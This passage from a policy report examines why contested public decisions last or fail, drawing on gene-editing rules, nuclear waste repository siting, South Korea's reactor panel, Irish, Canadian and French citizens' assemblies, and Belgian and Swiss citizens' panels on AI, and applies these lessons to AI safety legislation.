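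England moved faster than the EU, but its new rules may not last long. Parliament passed a law on "precision bred" plants and animals in 2023, and regulations for plants took effect on November 13, 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Finalizes Precision Breeding Rules for Plants*. The regulations did not require food labels. A campaign group, two organic farmers and a food journalist challenged them in court, partly because organic farmers can lose their certification if edited plants enter their supply chain.

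In June 2026 the High Court ruled in *Beyond GM & Ors v Secretary of State* (Johnson, 2026) that the decision to make the regulations was irrational, because officials had wrongly told the minister that he could require labels only on seeds. The judge accepted that attracting companies to England before the EU changed its rules was a logical reason to hurry, but held that the minister could not properly decide against wider labels, or against looking into their costs, without knowing that he could require such labels.

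The judge left open what should happen to the regulations. *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing* (Case, 2026) reported in October that the court would return to that question the next month. Meanwhile, 19 days after the ruling, a minister who had been in office for 11 days decided to keep the no-labeling policy. The same claimants have brought a second case over that decision, according to GMWatch's *Court papers reveal Defra's secret bid*.

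A trade agreement may end England's gene-editing rules anyway. In July 2026 the research center CITP (2026) still reported that Britain expected to keep its own gene-editing rules in negotiations with the EU. British Agriculture Bureau's *EU-UK SPS Deal* says that under the agreement that followed, England's rules will remain until July 2028, and then the EU's new law will apply across the whole country. England's rules would then have lasted about two years and eight months. Morrison (2026), in *Has agri-food innovation taken a bullet?*, describes the industry as pleased about easier trade but worried about losing a faster approval process. Public understanding of gene editing seems to have had little to do with any of this.

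### From crops to AI

Regulators approved GM food and many people resisted it, whereas most people want more regulation of AI than they have. The best parallel for an AI safety law is therefore the European restriction on GM crops, not the American approvals. This parallel is encouraging for people who want such laws, because the restriction outlasted the peak of public anger by more than two decades even though the public knew little about genetics.

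But the European restriction had an advantage that most AI rules lack, because companies needed permission to sell a GM crop. When governments disagreed, the crop stayed off the market. In most places, a company can release an AI model unless a law stops it, so disagreement among governments favors release. A law requiring approval before release would reverse this, and deadlock would then help preserve the restriction. Deadlock would do much less to protect a duty to publish a safety policy or report incidents, because a hostile government could simply fail to enforce it.

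Shoppers could also refuse GM food, which gave supermarkets a commercial reason to drop it long before most people had learned anything about genes. But refusing to use an AI model doesn't protect someone from criminals who use it to attack a hospital. Vermont's labels may therefore be a poor guide to AI transparency laws. If the labels reduced opposition by giving shoppers control over what they ate, publishing developers' safety policies may not reassure people in the same way, because someone who finds a policy inadequate can't opt out of the risk.

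The gene-editing law shows how an older law can stay in force but cover less as technology changes. The EU kept its GM law but exempted many of the newest plants from its main requirements. Lawmakers could do the same with AI by leaving a well-known safety act in place and exempting a new kind of model. There was a reasonable scientific case that the exempted plants were no riskier than ordinary crops. Most voters would have no way of judging a similar claim about AI models, and they might not hear that anyone had made it.

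## What happened to nuclear waste and power plant siting

Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and most specialists want to bury it hundreds of meters down in stable rock. The whole country benefits from the repository, but one community has to live above it. Governments have tried overruling these communities, informing them, paying them and letting them refuse. The results are evidence about whether a contested decision lasts because people understand it, because they think the procedure was fair, or because they could have said no.

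### Yucca Mountain

A 1982 law required the US Department of Energy to compare several nuclear waste sites before the president chose one. In 1986 the department picked three candidates, in Nevada, Texas and Washington state. The next year Congress ended the comparison early with a law that Nevadans called the "Screw Nevada bill." It made Yucca Mountain, about 90 miles northwest of Las Vegas, the only candidate. The department still had to study the site fully and get a license to build there, as the Congressional Research Service's *Yucca Mountain* (2015) explains. When the 1987 law passed, the Speaker of the House came from Texas and the majority leader from Washington state, while Nevada had only two representatives.

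Nevada kept the right to veto the Yucca Mountain site, but a simple majority in each house of Congress could override the veto. According to PBS NewsHour's *Bush Approves Yucca Nuclear Waste Site* (2002), the energy secretary told President Bush in February 2002 that 12 years and $6.8 billion of study had shown the site to be sound, and Bush approved it. Nevada's governor vetoed the decision in April. The House voted 306 to 117 in May to override the veto, the Las Vegas Sun reported, and the Senate followed in July.

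The project collapsed anyway. Harry Reid, a Nevada senator who had fought the repository for two decades, became Senate majority leader in 2007, and Barack Obama opposed it when he ran for president. In 2010 the department tried to withdraw its license application. A licensing board refused, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission then suspended the proceeding for lack of money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Closing Yucca Mountain* (2012). A court later ordered the commission to use the funds it still had. In 2015 its staff finished their review and found that the repository would meet the safety standards, although the department lacked some of the land and water rights it needed. Congress has not paid for the rest of the licensing process.

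Ignorance among experts was therefore not the main problem. Giving Nevadans more information did not win them over either. In the early 1990s the nuclear industry ran advertisements in the state to explain why the repository would be safe. James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz reported in 1993 that more viewers said the advertisements had made them less favorable to the repository than said they had become more favorable.

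Trust seems to have mattered more. Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues surveyed 1,001 Nevadans for *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (1990). Their willingness to accept the repository depended on how serious they thought the risk to future generations was and whether they trusted the Department of Energy to manage the repository safely. Many had reason to doubt that it would. Yucca Mountain borders the land where the federal government had tested nuclear weapons while telling people downwind that they were safe. Congress had also chosen Nevada before the department finished comparing the sites, so the later studies could easily look like attempts to justify the choice.

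Reid's power explains much of the outcome, and a state with the same objections but less influential senators might have a repository today. But a project that takes decades gives its opponents many elections to gain that kind of power. Congress overrode Nevada's objections in 2002, but the project's supporters then had to win again every year that Congress passed a budget.

Yucca Mountain is still the only site the law allows, but nobody is carrying out that law. A White House plan leaked in July 2026 proposed storing waste in willing states instead (Northey and Camacho, 2026, *Leaked document reveals White House nuclear waste plan*). The administration then selected five candidate states, with more than 95,000 metric tons of waste waiting around the country (Patteson, 2026, *Five states selected as candidates for nuclear waste storage*). A bill by Nevada's senators would permanently rule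 out Yucca Mountain (Portuondo, 2026, *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal*).

### Eurajoki and Östhammar

Finland and Sweden also began by looking for suitable rock, and also met protests. In *Role of the host communities in final disposal of spent nuclear fuel*, Kari, Kojo and Lehtonen (2021) describe how both countries changed their approach. SKB, the Swedish nuclear waste company, stopped its test drilling in 1985. The Finnish power company TVO named Ikaalinen as its first investigation site in 1986. Because of local resistance and press attention after the Chernobyl accident, it gave up on the site before work had properly begun.

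A 1987 Finnish law requires the host municipality's approval before the government can approve a repository in principle. Swedish municipalities have a similar veto, and an environment minister promised that the government would not consider overruling it. The minister also promised that a municipality would keep its veto even if it let SKB investigate the rock, so it could learn more without committing to host a repository.

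In 1992 SKB wrote to every municipality in Sweden asking for volunteers. Only a few remote ones were interested, and voters in two of them, Storuman and Malå, later rejected further work in local referendums. SKB then turned to places that already had nuclear facilities, including Östhammar, home of the Forsmark power plant. In Finland, the waste company Posiva, which TVO had helped set up, chose Eurajoki, home of the Olkiluoto plant.

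| | Eurajoki, Finland | Östhammar, Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| How the company approached it | TVO named it as a possible site in 1987 without asking for formal consent | SKB asked in 1995 whether it would take part in a study |
| Who checked the safety case | The national regulator | The national regulator, and the municipality with its own advisers |
| Who paid for local review | Nobody | The national Nuclear Waste Fund |
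| Council vote | Yes in 2000, if the waste was only Finnish | Yes in 2020, by 38 to 7 with 3 abstaining |
| Government license to build | 2015 | 2022 |
| Status in December 2026 | Licensed to operate, but not yet in use | Under construction |

Östhammar spent 25 years informing itself. It set up committees with members from every party on the council and hired a regional university to review SKB's work. Before it allowed drilling, it demanded unlimited access to the results, as well as progress reports that residents could understand. From 2011 to 2013 it held a "dialogue tour" with 50 stops and ran courses for the people in its repository organization, on subjects from thermodynamics to environmental ethics.

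Eurajoki did very little of this. Loviisa, another Finnish candidate, asked the state to pay for municipalities to review Posiva's plans, but got no money. The main forum for public discussion did not cover safety. Eurajoki's joint committees with the companies dealt mostly with practical matters such as taxes and the progress of the drilling. When Eurajoki commented on the construction license in 2013, it relied entirely on Finland's radiation safety regulator, STUK, and added no conditions of its own.

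Both councils said yes, so years of local study were not necessary for consent. Those years of study also did not produce a well-informed population in Östhammar. The dialogue tour drew about 300 comments, so at most just over 1% of the municipality's 22,400 people commented. Most of the teaching went to politicians and officials, and even they deferred to experts. Some councillors wanted to postpone the vote until the authorities had reviewed new research on how the copper waste canisters corrode. According to the municipality's own account, the vice mayor replied that the council relied on the Swedish regulator as the expert.

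Local knowledge probably strengthened Östhammar's bargaining position more than it increased the municipality's willingness to accept the repository. Councillors who understood SKB's reports could ask for corrections and get them. Having followed the regulator's work for years, they also had better grounds for trusting it, which would satisfy Cristina Lafont's condition for non-blind deference. In a 2020 local poll, 82% of respondents supported SKB's plans, according to *Swedish community votes ‘yes’ for a Geological Disposal Facility*.

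Finland granted the world's first operating license for a deep geological repository for used nuclear fuel on October 22, 2026, more than 40 years after the program began. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that the ministry originally wanted an opinion from STUK, the nuclear regulator, by the end of 2023. STUK took until August 2026, which suggests that it did more than approve what the industry sent it. STUK must also inspect the facility before any fuel goes underground. Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the expected time for this, though Posiva has given no date. Work on the Swedish repository started in January 2025, according to the same article.

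### Jobs, reactors and trust

Besides having a veto, both Nordic municipalities already depended economically on nuclear power, which gave their projects another advantage over Yucca Mountain. According to *Östhammar and the Repository*, a presentation by Östhammar's mayor (Sjöberg, 2024), the Forsmark plant and SKB are two of the municipality's largest private employers. In 2010, TVO and Posiva provided almost a third of Eurajoki's tax revenue.

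Money seems to have helped persuade Eurajoki to accept a repository. It opposed one throughout the 1980s but had dropped its opposition by the mid-1990s. Because it could still refuse, it was able to make financial requests of the government. In March 1999 it asked for a higher property tax rate on the repository than on a power plant. Six months later, the government proposed extending the higher rate for nuclear facilities to repositories.

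Nuclear towns also have less to lose from a repository. Eurajoki already stored spent fuel above ground, so refusing a repository would not have rid the town of waste. Nevada has no nuclear power plants, so all the commercial waste would have come from other states.

National habits of trust also matter, though Kari and colleagues say that Eurajoki's residents had great confidence in the regulator, STUK, and much less in the government. A regulator with STUK's reputation might have persuaded more Nevadans, but such a reputation takes more than a year or two to build.

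These differences make it hard to say how much the veto contributed. It may not have changed many people's minds. Storuman, Malå and Ikaalinen were able to resist, and the companies moved on until they found places that would agree. A right to refuse may therefore make decisions durable by steering projects toward willing hosts. In 1987, by contrast, Congress removed the alternatives and left an unwilling state as the only candidate.

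Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization, which the nuclear industry funds, asked for communities willing to host a waste site in 2010, and 22 volunteered. In November 2024 it chose a site in northwestern Ontario, after the town of Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation both agreed to go ahead. Ignace is hundreds of kilometers from the nearest nuclear plant, yet 77% of participants in its community vote were in favor. In South Bruce, the other finalist, which is much closer to a large plant, only 51% voted yes in a referendum. This suggests that communities can consent without being familiar with reactors, and that familiarity doesn't guarantee a comfortable majority.

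But Ignace also stood to receive about C$170 million over several decades, so the Canadian case can't separate the effect of seeking consent from the effect of money. The organization chose the site only two years ago and does not expect to open the repository until the 2040s. Eagle Lake First Nation says the site is on its territory and has gone to court because nobody asked for its consent, so even with a willing host, the project faces a dispute over who the host is.

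### Paying people to accept waste

In 1993 Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked 305 people living near a proposed nuclear waste repository in central Switzerland whether they would accept it, and 50.8% said yes. The researchers then asked the same people whether they would accept it if parliament paid every resident of the host community a yearly sum. Acceptance fell to 24.6%, so at least half of those who had said yes changed their answer. Economists would normally expect payment to increase acceptance.

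The payments ranged from about $2,200 to $6,500 per person a year, and their size made no clear difference. When the researchers raised the offer to people who had turned it down, only one person accepted. In a second survey of 206 residents, acceptance fell from 41.0% to 27.4%, according to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013).

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argued in 1997 that money crowded out a sense of duty. Some residents had been willing to help solve a national problem. Once somebody offered to pay them, saying yes no longer felt like a contribution to the common good, and the money was not enough to replace that motive.

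Another possible explanation is that a generous offer might signal that the repository is dangerous. When Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked about this, only about 6% of respondents saw a link between the size of the payment and the risk, but people may not recognize what has influenced them. Schnedler and Vanberg (2014) note that theories of this kind fit only about a third of the economic experiments in one review. Their examples of a poor fit are simple tasks such as sorting papers, where people learn nothing about the task from the payment. Nuclear waste is a more plausible fit, because residents cannot judge the danger for themselves.

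Schnedler and Vanberg propose that people sometimes hold back to attract a larger reward. A village with suitable rock has the bargaining power to do this. The responses to the higher offers count against this explanation, though people may have been waiting for an even better offer.

The surveys also asked the same people twice about an imaginary payment, and the second question may have made them suspicious. Later experiments give mixed results. *Does financial compensation increase the acceptance of power lines?* (2017) reports a large randomized experiment on new power lines in Germany, in which personal payments lowered acceptance and payments to the community made no difference. But Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues found in a 2022 randomized experiment that economic incentives made people less inclined to benefit from nuclear power while refusing to have the waste nearby.

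The vote in Wolfenschiessen, the actual host village, was less discouraging than the Swiss surveys. There, 63% of voters agreed to host the company that would build the repository, according to *Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg*. The village stood to gain financially, so money at least did not prevent a yes. How a payment comes about may matter. Eurajoki proposed its own tax. Östhammar and its rival Oskarshamn negotiated a package worth at least €160 million, which would be hard to call a bribe for saying yes because 75% of it would go to the municipality that did *not* get the repository.

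Wolfenschiessen consented, but the project also needed a mining permit from the canton of Nidwalden, where 52.5% of voters rejected the project in 1995. In 2002, 57.5% voted against a more limited proposal for a test tunnel, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The head of the Swiss waste agency told Swissinfo that the industry was upset that a canton with 28,000 voters could decide for the whole country. The national government later removed the cantons' veto. Nidwalden voted anyway in 2011, and nearly 80% opposed the repository, according to World Nuclear News' *Local voters in favour of new Swiss plant*. The agency has since chosen a different site, north of Zurich.

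Similarly, in Nevada, officials in Nye County, where Yucca Mountain is located, wanted the licensing to continue, while the state fought it. In both places, the people closest to the site could expect jobs or money, while their neighbors could expect mainly the risk. Defining the "host community" more broadly therefore tends to turn approval into opposition.

### South Korea's reactor panel

South Korea used deliberation instead of a local veto. Moon Jae-in, who became president in May 2017, had promised to phase out nuclear power and stop work on two reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6, which were almost 30% complete. He suspended construction and said the government would follow the judgment of a citizens' panel.

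Pollsters first interviewed about 20,000 people by telephone. The organizers then selected 500 volunteers to match the population in age, sex and opinion of the reactors, and 471 completed the process. They received written materials and online lectures for a month and met for three days in October. The official committee in charge reported how their opinions changed:

| | First survey | Partway through | Near the end | Final choice |
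|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resume construction | 36.6% | 44.7% | 57.2% | 59.5% |
| Stop construction | 27.6% | 30.7% | 39.4% | 40.5% |
| Undecided | 35.8% | 24.6% | 3.3% | Not an option |

The participants learned a good deal. Their average score on an eight-question quiz rose from about 3 to 6. At first sight, this also seems to have made them much more favorable to the reactors, since support rose by 23 percentage points. But opposition rose by 13 points, because so many people had started out undecided. Among those who had an opinion in the first survey, the share who wanted to resume was

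36.6 / (36.6 + 27.6) ≈ 57%,

compared with 59.5% at the end. The overall balance hardly moved. What changed was that a third of the group went from having no view to having one. There were larger shifts beneath the average, especially among participants in their twenties, whose support for building went from about 18% to 57%.

On nuclear power in general, 53% of the panel wanted the country to reduce its use, 36% wanted to maintain it, and 10% wanted to expand it. Moon accepted both results. Construction resumed within weeks, and his government canceled plans for six other reactors.

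Work on Shin-Gori 5 and 6 continued under Moon's successor, Yoon Suk-yeol, who took office in 2022. But Yoon abandoned the phase-out, and in 2024 regulators allowed construction of two of the reactors Moon had canceled.

Yoon favored nuclear power and had no wish to stop Shin-Gori 5 and 6, so the panel can't be credited with protecting them from him. The phase-out is a better test of whether the panel's support could make a policy last, because the next government disagreed with it, and the support of a majority of the informed panel was not enough to save it. That majority was narrow, and the panel's main task had been to decide on the two reactors, so Yoon could discount its broader opinion. Moon had also carried out the phase-out through government energy plans, which a successor could change without a vote in parliament.

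A single construction decision is in any case easier to keep than a phase-out. Every month of work makes stopping more expensive, and once a reactor is running, the decision to build it no longer needs defending. A phase-out requires each new government to keep refusing new reactors and closing old ones, so a president who dislikes the policy can reverse it by allowing new reactors.

### Hosts for data centers, none for models

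Data centers, like repositories, need a site, and local opposition to them is growing. Towns that can refuse a data center can also bargain over noise, water and electricity prices, as Eurajoki bargained over tax. But refusing a data center does little to protect anyone from the AI models that would run in it, because residents face the same risk of a cyberattack or a loss of control over AI if the company builds in the next county instead.

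Nuclear companies could keep looking until they found a community that would accept the waste, and that community then bore most of the local risk. A frontier AI model has no equivalent host community, because no town or country can agree to bear the risk of a dangerous model on everyone else's behalf. If every affected group had a veto, somebody would almost certainly use it. If only the developer's own country could decide, the rest of the world would have no veto, like Nidwalden, and no vote either.

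A national legislature that had to approve the most dangerous AI releases would be the nearest equivalent to a municipal council, and it could prepare as Östhammar did. The municipality hired its own reviewers with money from a fund that Sweden's nuclear industry pays into. A fee on AI developers could let legislators, who now depend heavily on the companies for technical advice, hire reviewers too.

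Spent fuel can stay in storage while a council spends 25 years studying a disposal site, as Östhammar's did. AI companies release new models every few months, so representatives would have to agree on general standards instead of examining each model that slowly.

Such standards would be more like South Korea's phase-out than like its two reactors. Regulators would have to apply them to every new model, under governments that may not want them, and a government could drop them without wasting money already spent on construction.

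## Does the wider public accept what citizens' assemblies decide?

South Korea's citizens' panel favored a nuclear phase-out, but the next president reversed it. An assembly on AI would have a better chance of protecting a law if voters accepted its judgment, because politicians who overruled it would risk angering them. Referendums are the most direct test of whether voters accept such judgments, since the whole electorate votes on a question that a small group has already studied.

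### Five Irish referendums

Ireland has repeatedly asked panels chosen largely by lot to consider changes to its constitution, which only a referendum can amend. Voters approved some of the resulting proposals and rejected others.

| Referendum | What the panel recommended | Proposal on the ballot | Yes vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage, May 2015 | Allow same-sex marriage | The same | 62% |
| President's age, May 2015 | Lower the minimum age for candidates, then 35 | Lower it to 21 | 27% |
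| Abortion, May 2018 | Let parliament legislate, and allow abortion without restriction as to reasons | Remove the constitutional ban and let parliament legislate | 66% |
| Family, March 2024 | Protect families that are not based on marriage | Recognize families founded on "other durable relationships" | 32% |
| Care, March 2024 | Oblige the state to take "reasonable measures" to support care in the home and the wider community | Have the state "strive" to support care within families | 26% |

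A convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair produced the first two recommendations. The others came from assemblies of 99 citizens and a chair.

Supporters of citizens' assemblies most often cite Ireland's abortion vote. Since 1983 the constitution had given a fetus a right to life equal to its mother's, which ruled out abortion in nearly all cases. In 2017, after five weekends of evidence and discussion, 87% of the assembly's members voted against keeping that provision in full, and 64% thought abortion should be lawful for any reason, though they disagreed about the time limit. Many politicians thought the members had gone further than the country would. A year later, 66% of voters voted to remove the ban.

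This is better evidence that the assembly anticipated public opinion than that it changed it. In an exit poll for the broadcaster RTÉ, about three-quarters of voters said they had not changed their minds in the previous five years, which began before the assembly existed. The assembly probably had more effect on politicians, who had avoided the subject for decades and now had some evidence that a liberal proposal could win.

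Politicians also edited the assembly's proposal, and the resulting law makes women wait three days before an abortion. In an Irish parliamentary debate (Oireachtas, 2026), deputies who wanted to abolish the wait pointed out that the assembly had not recommended it. A minister noted that an outline of the law had been part of the information campaign before the referendum. So voters who read the outline were approving the politicians' version, and parliament was still arguing about the wait eight years later.

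The two votes of May 2015 show that a panel's endorsement does not guarantee that voters will agree. The convention had recommended both changes, but on the same day voters approved the one on marriage and overwhelmingly rejected the one on the president's age. In the convention, 79% of members had supported the marriage change, but only about half had supported the age change. Politicians may therefore learn more from the size of a panel's majority than from its verdict.

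The defeats of 2024 are harder to interpret, because the government changed the assembly's wording. On care, it replaced a duty to take reasonable measures with a promise to "strive", and left out care in the wider community. Some disability campaigners and carers opposed the amendment because it promised so little, so someone who agreed with the assembly could have voted no. The family amendment was closer to the assembly's proposal, but "durable relationships" was the government's phrase, and opponents complained that nobody could say what it meant. Almost every party in parliament supported both amendments. Voters might have accepted the assembly's own wording, but they never got to vote on it, and the assembly had been over for nearly three years by the time of the referendums.

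These five votes are also not a fair sample of what Irish panels have recommended, because governments decide which recommendations to put to a referendum and have little reason to hold one they expect to lose.

### British Columbia

In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia asked 160 citizens to review how it elected its legislature. The organizers chose a man and a woman from each of the 79 electoral districts, plus two Indigenous members. After most of a year's work, the members voted 146 to 7 for the single transferable vote, a system in which voters rank the candidates and each district elects several of them. In May 2005, 57.7% of voters supported the plan, with majorities in 77 districts, but it failed because the government had required 60%.

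Fred Cutler, Richard Johnston and colleagues surveyed the province's voters and found that those who knew about the assembly were more likely to support its plan. Some trusted the members because they were ordinary people, and others because they had become experts. Few voters could have explained how the new system would count their votes, so voters seem to have used the assembly as a cue, as Californians used the insurers' opposition. But people who follow politics closely may have been more likely to hear of the assembly and more dissatisfied with the old system, in which case knowing about the assembly would explain less of the plan's support than it appears to.

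The province voted again on the same system in 2009, and support fell to 39%. The ballot paper named the assembly both times, so its name alone was evidently not enough to persuade people. Under the old system, the party with the most votes had lost in 1996, and the opposition had won only two seats in 2001. Those results were recent at the first vote, but by 2009 voters had less reason to be angry. The recommendations of an AI assembly that met soon after an accident could likewise lose support as people forgot why they had wanted them.

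Ontario's voters were less receptive from the start. In 2007 an assembly of 103 citizens voted 94 to 8 for a different electoral system, but only 37% of voters agreed. Many had heard little about the assembly, and people who don't know that an assembly met can't use its recommendation to decide how to vote.

Oregon tries to solve this problem by giving voters the panel's reasons. Since 2010, panels of about two dozen citizens have spent several days studying a ballot measure and then written a one-page statement, which the state includes in the pamphlet it mails to voters. In the first year, 21 of 24 members opposed a measure requiring longer prison sentences. In an experiment by John Gastil and colleagues, about two-thirds of voters who had not seen the statement supported the measure, compared with about 40% of those who were shown it. The measure still passed with 57% of the vote, presumably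 because many people never read the statement.

An effect of 25 points is much larger than in most information experiments. It also doesn't require the blind deference Cristina Lafont criticizes, because the statement gave reasons that readers could judge for themselves. But the sentencing measure was a favorable case, because it sounded attractive and had drawbacks that could be explained in a page. A page about how to test an AI model for dangerous abilities would be harder to write.

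### The French climate convention

After a fuel tax set off France's "yellow vest" protests of 2018 and 2019, President Emmanuel Macron asked an assembly of 150 citizens chosen by lot to find socially fair ways to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. He made an unusually strong promise to submit their proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or to the officials who write regulations, but France held no referendum on the assembly's work.

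The members met over seven weekends and delivered 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron accepted all but three, rejecting a lower motorway speed limit, a tax on dividends and a change to the preamble of the constitution. Parliament passed a climate law in July 2021 that adopted many of the others in weaker form. The convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half. It also wanted to make owners renovate poorly insulated homes, but the law mainly restricted landlords' ability to rent out the worst ones. Macron's promised referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution never took place, because the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording.

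The government claimed to have acted at least partly on a large majority of the convention's proposals, while the environmental news site Reporterre found that about 10% had been adopted as written. When the convention's members met again in February 2021 to judge the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

Louis-Gaëtan Giraudet and colleagues, who observed the convention, concluded that it created a consensus among its members but did not generate significant support among the wider public. A government could accept a proposal from a panel on AI that outsiders test advanced models, pass a law letting companies choose the outsiders, and truthfully say that it had acted on the proposal. The public could follow any resulting dispute more easily if the panel had stated which details it considered essential, as the French members did with their four-hour limit.

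### Experiments on people who were not there

Too many things influence referendums and climate laws for anyone to isolate the effect of an assembly. Researchers have therefore described hypothetical decisions to members of the public and randomly varied the role a citizens' panel played in making them.

Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere ran an experiment with 3,102 people in Belgium. Some read about a decision that politicians had made alone. Others read that a mini-public had advised the government, which then either adopted its recommendations or did not. Compared with politicians acting alone, a mini-public tended to raise political support when the government fully adopted its advice and to lower it otherwise. In an experiment by Micha Germann, Sofie Marien and Lala Muradova, the gain in perceived legitimacy also depended on whether politicians honored the panel's advice.

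A government that cares about its reputation should therefore not hold an assembly unless it is likely to follow the advice. Suppose that following the advice raises support by g, ignoring it lowers support by h, and the government expects to follow it with probability p. Holding the assembly raises expected support only if

p × g > (1 − p) × h, or p > h / (g + h).

If following a panel's advice does as much good as ignoring it does harm, the panel is worth holding only if the government has at least an even chance of following the advice. If ignoring it does twice as much harm, the chance has to be above two-thirds. On AI, a national government may be unable to promise those odds, because it can't control what other countries or foreign companies do. It could narrow the question to something it can decide, such as what its own regulator must publish.

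These experiments measure how people react to a few sentences about an imaginary case. Outside a survey, people would hear about an assembly from politicians and newspapers that disagreed about it, or not hear about it at all, so the effects would probably be smaller.

James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien examined why outsiders might accept a mini-public, and found that people who saw its members as "like me" also thought the process more legitimate. This supports the idea behind choosing members by lot, but researchers can't assign that feeling at random, and people who already like a panel may be more inclined to see its members as like them. The feeling could be hard to create with an assembly on AI. If hardly anyone accepts the invitation and the members then spend days with AI experts, a sceptic has some reason to think they are no longer like her.

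In an experiment by Sean Ingham and Ines Levin, people who learned what a deliberative panel had concluded moved closer to the panel's view on the policy itself. This gives some support to MacKenzie and Warren's claim that citizens can use a panel as a trusted proxy.

The hardest test for a panel is whether people accept a decision they dislike. Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues surveyed people in 15 Western European countries and found that support for citizens' assemblies was highest among those who were less educated, felt less competent in politics and distrusted political elites. This counts against Ballangé's worry that panels can't reach people who have lost confidence in the political system. But support also depended partly on whether people expected an assembly to reach the decision they wanted. A panel on AI might therefore start with the goodwill of people who distrust both parties,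 and lose some of it if it announces a result they dislike.

### Two panels on AI

Belgium's government held a citizens' panel on AI in 2024, while it chaired meetings of EU ministers. The Swiss university EPFL held one for French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The figures come from the organizers' own accounts, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (Belgium's EU presidency, 2024) and *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026).

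| | Belgium | French-speaking Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | 16,200 | 7,000 |
| People willing to take part | 1,170 (7.2%) | 177 (2.5%) |
| Members | 60 | 40 |
| Meetings | Three weekends | Two weekends |
| Result | Nine key messages | 20 proposals |
| Members' views of AI afterward | More trusting, less worried | More favorable |

Both panels dealt mainly with everyday uses of AI. The Belgian messages covered work, education, the economy, research, the environment, deepfakes, Europe's place in the world, global agreements and keeping humans involved in decisions. Some came close to severe risks. The members wanted humans to remain responsible for the use of AI in war, and called for global agreements, noting that countries already have them on nuclear weapons. They also wanted the EU to have the power to force companies to withdraw AI systems after misuse. But none of the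 nine messages was about people losing control of AI or using it to help make a biological weapon.

One reason may be the panel's design. The organizers let members choose the topics, starting from their own thoughts and feelings about AI, and deliberately left out explanations of how AI and its components work, on the grounds that citizens' expertise is "social and human, not technological." Leaving these out is defensible if the panel is meant to find out what people value, but less so if it is meant to show what the public would think once it understood the technology.

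In Switzerland, the organizers first surveyed the 734 people who answered their invitation, and drew the assembly from this group. Of these people, 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. When asked to choose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy, 40% chose preventing uncontrolled AI, according to the EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*. Only about one in ten people answered the invitation, so these figures may not represent the region. Still, this common concern hardly appears in the assembly's proposals. The members asked for a federal AI office, public education, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for human-made work, stronger copyright and a task force against cybercrime. They also asked for an independent body to audit compliance with ethical rules, the closest proposal to a testing regime for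 advanced models. In the preamble, they call for limits on AI's capacity to make decisions on its own.

The members had only four days for a subject as broad as AI, and they had to spend part of that time deciding what the main issues were. It is also easier to write a proposal about cybercrime or retraining than about a danger nobody has experienced. An assembly meant to advise on severe risks would probably need a narrower question, such as whether a company should have to prove that a model is safe before releasing it.

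### Who informs the informed

The Belgian organizers gave members the same questionnaire at the start and end. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8, and worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5, although the members warned of unemployment and lost pay in their message on work. The questionnaire measured attitudes, not knowledge. The "AI test" in the organizers' account was a trial of software for transcribing and summarizing the discussions and did not measure how much the members learned.

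The organizers saw these changes as proof that citizens' panels transform people. But the changes could equally reflect what this panel saw on its first weekend, when members watched demonstrations of 15 uses of AI and talked to the presenters. There was no comparison group, and by the end members knew which answers their hosts might like to hear.

Swiss members also became more favorable to AI, and the change was statistically significant. The audience at the Harvard talk on existential risk had moved the other way, and the small groups in Britain's GM debate had become more worried about GM crops. Learning about a technology does not seem to move opinion in any fixed direction. People can learn true things about AI by seeing 15 useful applications or by hearing an expert describe how it could escape control, so an organizer who chooses between these programs has a good deal of influence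 over what the "informed" public appears to think.

The Swiss assembly shows how an organizer's stake in the outcome could damage outsiders' trust even if nobody did anything wrong. The EPFL AI Center organized the assembly and helped pay for it, and its co-director, Marcel Salathé, gave the introductory lecture and spoke again the next day. One of the proposals was lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL and Apertus, a Swiss AI model that EPFL helped develop, among the examples. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and many people would support research funding without ever having heard Salathé speak. In the organizers' survey, 57% trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies, so a university is probably a better host than most. But opponents of the proposals could easily point out that EPFL stood to gain from one of them.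 An assembly on safety rules would be more persuasive if its organizers had no stake in the outcome and invited experts who disagreed about the size of the danger.

AI companies have sponsored some of the larger exercises. In 2023 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta held an online forum on how chatbots should behave, with more than 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. In 2025 the lab announced a forum on AI agents with several companies, including Meta, Oracle and PayPal. A group of 1,500 is much better than a panel of 40 at showing how opinion divides. But the forums were mostly about product design, and companies are free to ignore results they dislike.

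No authority had to act on the Belgian or Swiss results either. Belgian and EU officials responded to the Belgian panel at a ceremony in May 2024, but the organizers don't mention any duty to adopt its messages or explain a refusal. The panel finished its work after governments had negotiated the EU's AI Act, too late to influence the main law on its subject. Panel members complained that the Act classed deepfakes as low risk. The Swiss organizers offered their proposals as a basis for further academic and political discussion.

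Few people outside the two panels are likely to have formed a view of them. The Belgian members wrote that they were surprised by how little interest the country's media had shown in them. Their first request was for a large-scale effort to inform citizens about AI and its regulation.

### Ireland's proposed assembly on AI

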